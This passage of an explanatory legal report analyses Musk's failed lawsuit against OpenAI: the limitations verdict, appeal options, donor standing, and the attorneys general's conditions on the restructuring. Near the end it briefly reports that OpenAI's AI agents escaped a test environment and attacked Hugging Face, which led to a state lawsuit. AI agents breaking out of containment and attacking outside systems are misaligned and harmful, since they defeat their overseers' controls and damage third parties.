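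The defendants also argued that OpenAI had spent Musk's donations years before the cutoff, so any misuse of them must have happened by then. This argument is not decisive, because the donations paid for research, and Musk was suing over who ended up with that research. But the research had also moved into the for-profit before the cutoff, in 2019.

Gonzalez Rogers twice declined to decide before trial whether Musk sued too late, first on the defendants' motion to dismiss and again at summary judgment. Each time she held that the parties disagreed about the facts. On the motion to dismiss she had to assume that Musk's allegations were true, and the test at summary judgment also favored him. A judge can rarely decide from written filings what someone suspected in 2019 and whether he should have suspected more. In its summary judgment motion, OpenAI argued that the fraud and unjust enrichment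 claims were late, but it attacked the charitable trust claim, which was the main one, on other grounds.

### The jury's finding

The jurors, six women and three men, heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. On 18 May they took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had brought both claims too late. Daily Journal reported that they got no further than the first question on the verdict form, but MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) says they answered two of the eight questions, presumably one for each claim.

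Gonzalez Rogers had said before the verdict that she would very likely follow the advisory jury, and she adopted its finding immediately. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to Michigan Public (2026). The claim against Microsoft also failed, because it depended on the breach of trust claim.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. Savitt, representing OpenAI, told reporters that the decision was "a substantive one." He said the jury had found that Musk held his claims back to use against a competitor he could not beat in the marketplace.

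Savitt and Musk both claimed more than the verdict supports. The jurors decided that the claims were late, but they did not say which event started the limitations period, or whether Musk knew of the alleged harm or only should have suspected it. The verdict form had no question about why he waited, so Savitt's account of his motives remains an argument. Musk's version assumes that a theft took place, but a jury can find that someone had reason to suspect a wrong years ago without finding that the wrong occurred.

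Even so, it is misleading to call this finding a technicality, because the jurors had to weigh Musk's testimony against his own messages, and they did not accept that he had sued in time. His delay also mattered in practice, because someone who sues for a defendant's profits can wait to see whether there are any while other people take the risk. If Musk had sued in 2019, a court could have examined the new structure before Microsoft put most of its $13 billion into it and before OpenAI's employees had spent years working for shares. By 2024 the structure would have been far harder to undo.

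Musk is right that the finding does not decide his accusation. The finding also concerns only what he knew and when, so it does not determine whether anyone else would be too late to sue.

### What Musk could argue on appeal

On the day of the verdict, Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The headline of The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) suggests he had already appealed, but the article reports only his announcement. Parties normally have to wait until the trial court has decided every claim, and some were still open, so Musk's lawyer, Molo, planned to ask for permission to appeal early. Gonzalez Rogers had said she would issue a brief written ruling. It is unclear whether she had done so by December 2026, or whether Musk had filed a notice of appeal. His company xAI filed one in July in a separate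 trade-secret case against OpenAI, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

If the appeal goes ahead, Musk's main obstacle will be that he lost on a question of fact, as the judge pointed out (Fortune, 2026). Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an appeals court can set aside a trial judge's factual findings only if they are "clearly erroneous." It must also consider that the trial judge was better placed to assess the witnesses. Musk would have to show more than that another judge might have believed him, and the emails and the tweet make that difficult.

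The advisory jury's verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, the law professor Shari Diamond said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). The Ninth Circuit would review the judge's decision, and the rules require a judge who uses an advisory jury to state her own findings of fact. If she explained too little in her written ruling, the appeals court could send the case back for her to explain more. That would gain Musk some time, but she could reach the same result. Arguing that he deserved a binding jury would help him even less, because the advisory jurors were unanimous against him.

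Musk's better chance is to find a mistake of law, which an appeals court reviews afresh. Law professor Shubha Ghosh doubted even that would work, saying in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long* that such appeals are very rare because a time limit is "usually a clear rule." The length of the period is clear, but its start date is less so. California courts sometimes treat repeated breaches of a continuing duty as separate wrongs, each with its own time limit. Musk could argue that removing the caps in 2023 was a new breach, and that what he knew in 2019 could not make a claim over it late, though that claim would be smaller. He would still have to show that the court applied the wrong rule, not just that the jurors rejected his version of events.

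Altman's reassurances might also help Musk because California law expects less suspicion from people dealing with a fiduciary, someone legally bound to act in their interest or for a purpose they have entrusted to him. If Altman owed Musk a fiduciary duty, and the court held Musk to the ordinary standard of suspicion, the Ninth Circuit could order the evidence to be reconsidered. But both conditions are uncertain, and Musk's distrust of Altman would still weaken Musk's argument.

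### The claims still open

Swift (2026) reports in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* that the antitrust claims Gonzalez Rogers had postponed could still go to a second phase. The trial did not help those claims, as the judge said one thing she had taken from it was that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry."

OpenAI's counterclaims, which were also pending, accuse Musk of trying to damage the company through attacks in the press and on social media, harassing lawsuits, a pretextual demand for its records and a sham bid of $97.4 billion. Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss them in August 2025, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). The verdict on timing does not affect the claim about the bid, a bid Musk made after filing his own suit.

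OpenAI may find it hard to prove that the bid did much harm. It said Musk's conduct threatened its ability to raise money, but it closed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026. It could still argue that it would have raised money sooner or on better terms without him, though it would need evidence of what investors would have offered.

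## Who can hold an AI lab to its founding purpose

Musk's case ended because he filed too late, which left open who else may enforce OpenAI's mission. Unlike a business, a charity has no shareholders who can sue when its managers misuse its property, and the people it exists to help are usually too numerous and scattered to organize a lawsuit. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Charity law therefore leaves enforcement mainly to state attorneys general, who act for the public. This also protects charities from lawsuits by anyone who dislikes their decisions.

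### When a donor may sue

California let only the attorney general enforce a charitable trust until 1964, when the state supreme court decided *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, according to the summary judgment order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. *Holt* also allowed people with a "sufficient special interest" in a charity, such as its trustees, to sue. The state court saw practical problems in relying on the attorney general alone, and it thought trustees were too few to burden charities with excessive litigation. Justice Traynor added, in a nonbinding remark, that donors who had directed their gifts to particular purposes also had an interest.

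In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a California appeals court let a donor sue to enforce the conditions of its gift. The donor had endowed a chair in cardiothoracic surgery to support basic research. If UCLA did not meet the conditions, the chair would go to another California medical school. UCLA accepted the gift but failed to hire a qualified professor. The court rejected UCLA's argument that only the attorney general could sue.

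Section 5142 of the California Corporations Code lists who may sue over a breach of charitable trust: the corporation itself, members suing in its name, its officers and directors, and anyone with a contractual, property or reversionary interest (a right to get property back) in the assets. The attorney general may also sue, or may authorize a private person, called a relator, to do so. Musk had left the board years earlier. He and Zilis asked Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, for relator status, and Bonta refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

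Musk's remaining basis for standing was his interest as a donor. When Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk a preliminary injunction in March 2025, she wrote in a footnote that any standing had to come from an interest in OpenAI's assets. She found his interest sufficient for the moment because he claimed to be a settlor, someone who creates a trust by giving property to it. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts* includes settlors among those who may sue.

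Musk's right to sue depended on the existence of a trust, which he was also trying to prove. Without a trust he was not a settlor, and Fortune reported that he would then have no standing. In a passage quoted by Firstpost, the judge called it "debatable" whether his emails and social media posts were enough to create a trust.

But she also wrote that if a trust existed, the balance of fairness "would certainly tip" toward Musk. Law360 reported that she offered him an early trial because of the public interest at stake. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford Law School took her to mean that there might well be a trust and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that she needed more evidence (NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025)). That seems right, since she would hardly have offered an early trial on a claim she thought hopeless.

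At summary judgment, OpenAI argued that California had never adopted the Third Restatement's rule on settlors. Gonzalez Rogers replied that California courts regularly rely on the Third Restatement. She added that Musk had a special interest anyway, because he had kept a right to advise on where his money went and had some evidence of conditions on his donations.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any legal interest by donating through donor-advised funds. It cited *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, in which a donor lost a suit against his own fund over its fees. The judge distinguished that case because Musk was suing the charity that had received the money, over conditions allegedly attached to it. She added that a contrary ruling would make many charitable trusts harder to enforce.

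Her ruling is generous to donors, and no appeals court has reviewed it. It also goes somewhat further than *L.B.*, where the donor had set conditions and named other schools that could take over the gift. Musk had to piece his terms together from emails and his own testimony.

### Suing on the charity's behalf

Gonzalez Rogers was much stricter about claims that belonged to OpenAI. Musk and Zilis had also sued "derivatively as members of OpenAI," seeking to recover the losses that Altman and Brockman's alleged disloyalty had caused the nonprofit. She had already held in March that they had no standing to do this, and her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed the remaining derivative claims on 1 May. After that, Musk could try to enforce conditions on his own gifts, but not the duties that OpenAI's directors owed to OpenAI.

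In his April 2026 notice, Musk blurred that distinction by asking for the money to go to the nonprofit. OpenAI called this "the definition of a derivative action" and said the judge had already barred it.

That objection is too broad for Musk's own gifts. Any donor who enforces a charitable trust seeks a benefit for its purpose. If that alone made a claim derivative, a settlor's right to sue would be of little use. But Musk's request also covered any profits Altman and Brockman had made from self-dealing, whether or not they were connected to his gifts. A claim that directors enriched themselves at a charity's expense belongs to the charity, and Musk had lost that claim a year earlier. The judge could have allowed recovery of gains traceable to his gifts and refused the rest, but the dismissal left the question open.

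### The orders Musk wanted besides money

Musk asked for a permanent injunction requiring the nonprofit and the for-profit to honor commitments to "safety-first AI development, open research" and the broad benefit of humanity. The court would have supervised any product release, fundraising or corporate transaction that affected those commitments, and could have punished violations as contempt.

OpenAI replied that a federal judge would have to manage a Delaware nonprofit indefinitely, with no workable limit, and would displace the attorneys general, who had spent more than a year reviewing the same structure. OpenAI was right that the order would be hard to apply. A judge can tell whether a company has published its research, but she has no test for deciding whether releasing a model is "safety-first". Musk's notice mentioned the J. Paul Getty Trust, which had an independent overseer after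 its head committed financial misconduct. An overseer would have been more practical, but Musk did not ask for one at OpenAI.

Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and both Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit. He cited two California cases in which courts had removed charity directors, but the attorney general had brought both. OpenAI pointed to section 5223 of the Corporations Code, under which only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general may seek a director's removal. This is a strong argument against removing Altman from the board, but a weaker one against removing the two men as officers, because the section concerns directors. OpenAI also objected that Musk had never pleaded this remedy and had no evidence to support it.

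The order Musk called most fundamental would have unwound the 2025 recapitalization. He cited *Steves & Sons v. JELD-WEN* (2021), in which an appeals court upheld an order unwinding a merger even though the plaintiff, a private company, had sued four years after the merger closed. The case helps answer the objection that the recapitalization was already complete. But it was an antitrust case, and federal antitrust law expressly lets private parties seek injunctions. Musk cited no case in which a donor had undone a charity's restructuring.

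Musk's own earlier positions were a bigger problem. In seeking the preliminary injunction, he had argued that the court should stop OpenAI's plan unless the attorneys general approved it. When they cleared a revised plan, he did not try to block it. His nonprofit expert, David Schizer, testified that his concern was "not this [2025] transaction itself" but earlier restructurings. In March 2026, Molo told the judge that the role of the attorneys general had "nothing to do with the issues in the case," but three weeks later Musk asked her to overturn the plan they had approved.

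### What the attorneys general obtained

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review in October 2024, after learning that OpenAI planned to remove its for-profit arm from the nonprofit's control. She hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the plan, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 under pressure from both offices. In October 2025, both offices agreed not to object to a revised plan, on conditions set out in Jennings's announcement and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

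| Condition | What OpenAI agreed to | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit alone appoints the for-profit's directors and can remove them. The for-profit needs its approval to change its mission or sell material assets. | The nonprofit's board, through a special class of shares; the attorneys general, if the board neglects its duties |
| Safety | The for-profit's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. A committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. | The committee, through a contract between the nonprofit and the for-profit; the attorneys general |
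| Notice | The nonprofit gives California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction of its special rights. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes. | The attorney general of the state concerned |
| Continuing review | Senior staff of the for-profit meet California's lawyers quarterly, and members of a nonprofit board committee meet them twice a year. The for-profit publishes a yearly report on its mission. | California's attorney general |

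Only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to the California agreement. Either can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The agreement has no clause letting donors, employees or members of the public enforce it. Jennings can act as the legal representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries.

The conditions leave important gaps. The 21 days give California time to go to court, but the agreement gives it no express veto. The nonprofit's board may also give up its special shares, and its control with them. Under the for-profit's rules, other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The group, which had campaigned against the original plan, also noted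 that a document defining the safety committee's powers is not public.

### Whether this protects the mission

Not For Private Gain considered the final structure much better than OpenAI's first proposal but still "inherently contrary" to its charitable mission. Under the 2019 structure, the mission took priority over profit in every decision. Now it takes priority only in decisions about safety and security, and directors must balance it against shareholders' interests in other decisions. The group gave lobbying as an example of a decision where the two might conflict.

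The nonprofit also lost its right to govern any AGI that OpenAI built and its right to all profits above the investors' cap. Losing those profits may matter less than it seems, because Gonzalez Rogers's summary judgment order put the 2019 cap "north of $250 billion." The nonprofit would have waited a long time for that money, while its current shares already have a market value.

A group of former OpenAI employees had tried to defend nonprofit control in court. Their proposed brief supporting Musk called this control a "fundamental safeguard ensuring OpenAI would never stray" from its mission. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues before her. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) then quoted the brief to Bonta in defense of the 2019 structure. This was a fair point against Musk's claim that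 the 2019 structure was a betrayal. But the employees were defending nonprofit control, which OpenAI had been planning to remove until ten days before its letter.

OpenAI was replying to a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations that had petitioned Bonta in April 2025 to block the restructuring, have the charity's assets properly valued and transfer them to charities independent of OpenAI. OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" and said the nonprofit would stay in control. The accusation was unfair, because the petitioners' complaint about control matched the plan OpenAI had announced in December 2024 and still held when they wrote.

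OpenAI had a better answer on the assets, which it said the nonprofit had transferred in 2019 in exchange for a stake of equal value, based on an independent valuation. If so, the nonprofit did not give its property away, though no court has tested the valuation. OpenAI also said that many investors had refused to fund it under the old structure, and that without their money the mission would be left to competitors with no charitable purpose.

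Legal scholars have questioned whether attorneys general can hold nonprofits to their purpose alone. Musk's notice cited a 2023 law journal article by Morgan Wahler on the "insufficiencies" of attorney general enforcement. Bonta and Jennings won real changes to OpenAI's plan, but such agreements depend on states continuing to monitor compliance and on the nonprofit's directors using their powers against a company that most of them also help run.

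The trial produced some evidence that the safety committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested two delays to model releases and had caused others by asking for more information, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization." Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the for-profit.

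In July 2026, two months after the verdict, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is not publicly known whether the safety committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. In September the nonprofit appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board, meeting the requirement for a second director who does not also sit on the for-profit's board. Nine of the eleven directors still sat on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year.

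Bonta sued the nonprofit and the for-profit over the attack in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of misleading and endangering the public. The suit shows he is willing to take OpenAI to court after agreeing to its restructuring. But its caption cites the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which he could use against any company, so the suit may do little to test OpenAI's special duties as a charity.

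After the verdict, the donors' group Philanthropy Roundtable regretted in *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* that the court had not decided whether an informal agreement between founders could bind a charity. The trial might not have settled this anyway, because Musk had already dropped his implied contract claim. The group promotes a model bill that would give donors a clearer right to sue.

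Molo warned jurors that if OpenAI escaped liability, anyone could take over a nonprofit and use its assets to make money, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved* (2026). But a finding that one donor sued too late does not permit anyone to do that.

### What another lab would need to do

Founders who want someone other than the state to enforce their commitments should write them into a signed gift agreement before anyone gives money. The terms need to be specific enough for a judge to enforce, such as a ban on transferring the charity's models to a company it does not control. A promise to open source technology "when applicable" lets the lab decide when the promise applies. If the money will pass through a donor-advised fund, the conditions should be in the agreement with the charity that finally receives it.

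The agreement should also say what happens after a breach. The gift in *L.B.* is a useful model, because the chair would have gone to another medical school. A lab's donors could require that their money, or the assets it paid for, pass to another named charity. That charity would then have a contractual or property interest of the kind section 5142 recognizes. Philanthropy Roundtable warns that courts do not always treat gift agreements as binding contracts, so the agreement should state that it is a binding contract and name who can enforce it.

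An independent charity with its own lawyers would probably be a better enforcer than a founder who may later start a competitor. It would need a right to see the lab's records and a duty to act when the lab first moves staff or technology into a business. If the two sides want to negotiate, they can sign an agreement pausing the time limit for suing. Protests like Musk's, made in emails and tweets, do not pause it.

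Strict conditions can also make it harder for a lab to raise money. OpenAI's founders concluded within two years that donations would not pay for AGI, and a lab that could never change its structure might have had to stop trying to build it. An agreement could allow changes with the enforcer's consent, so that the lab could raise capital but could not release itself from its promise.
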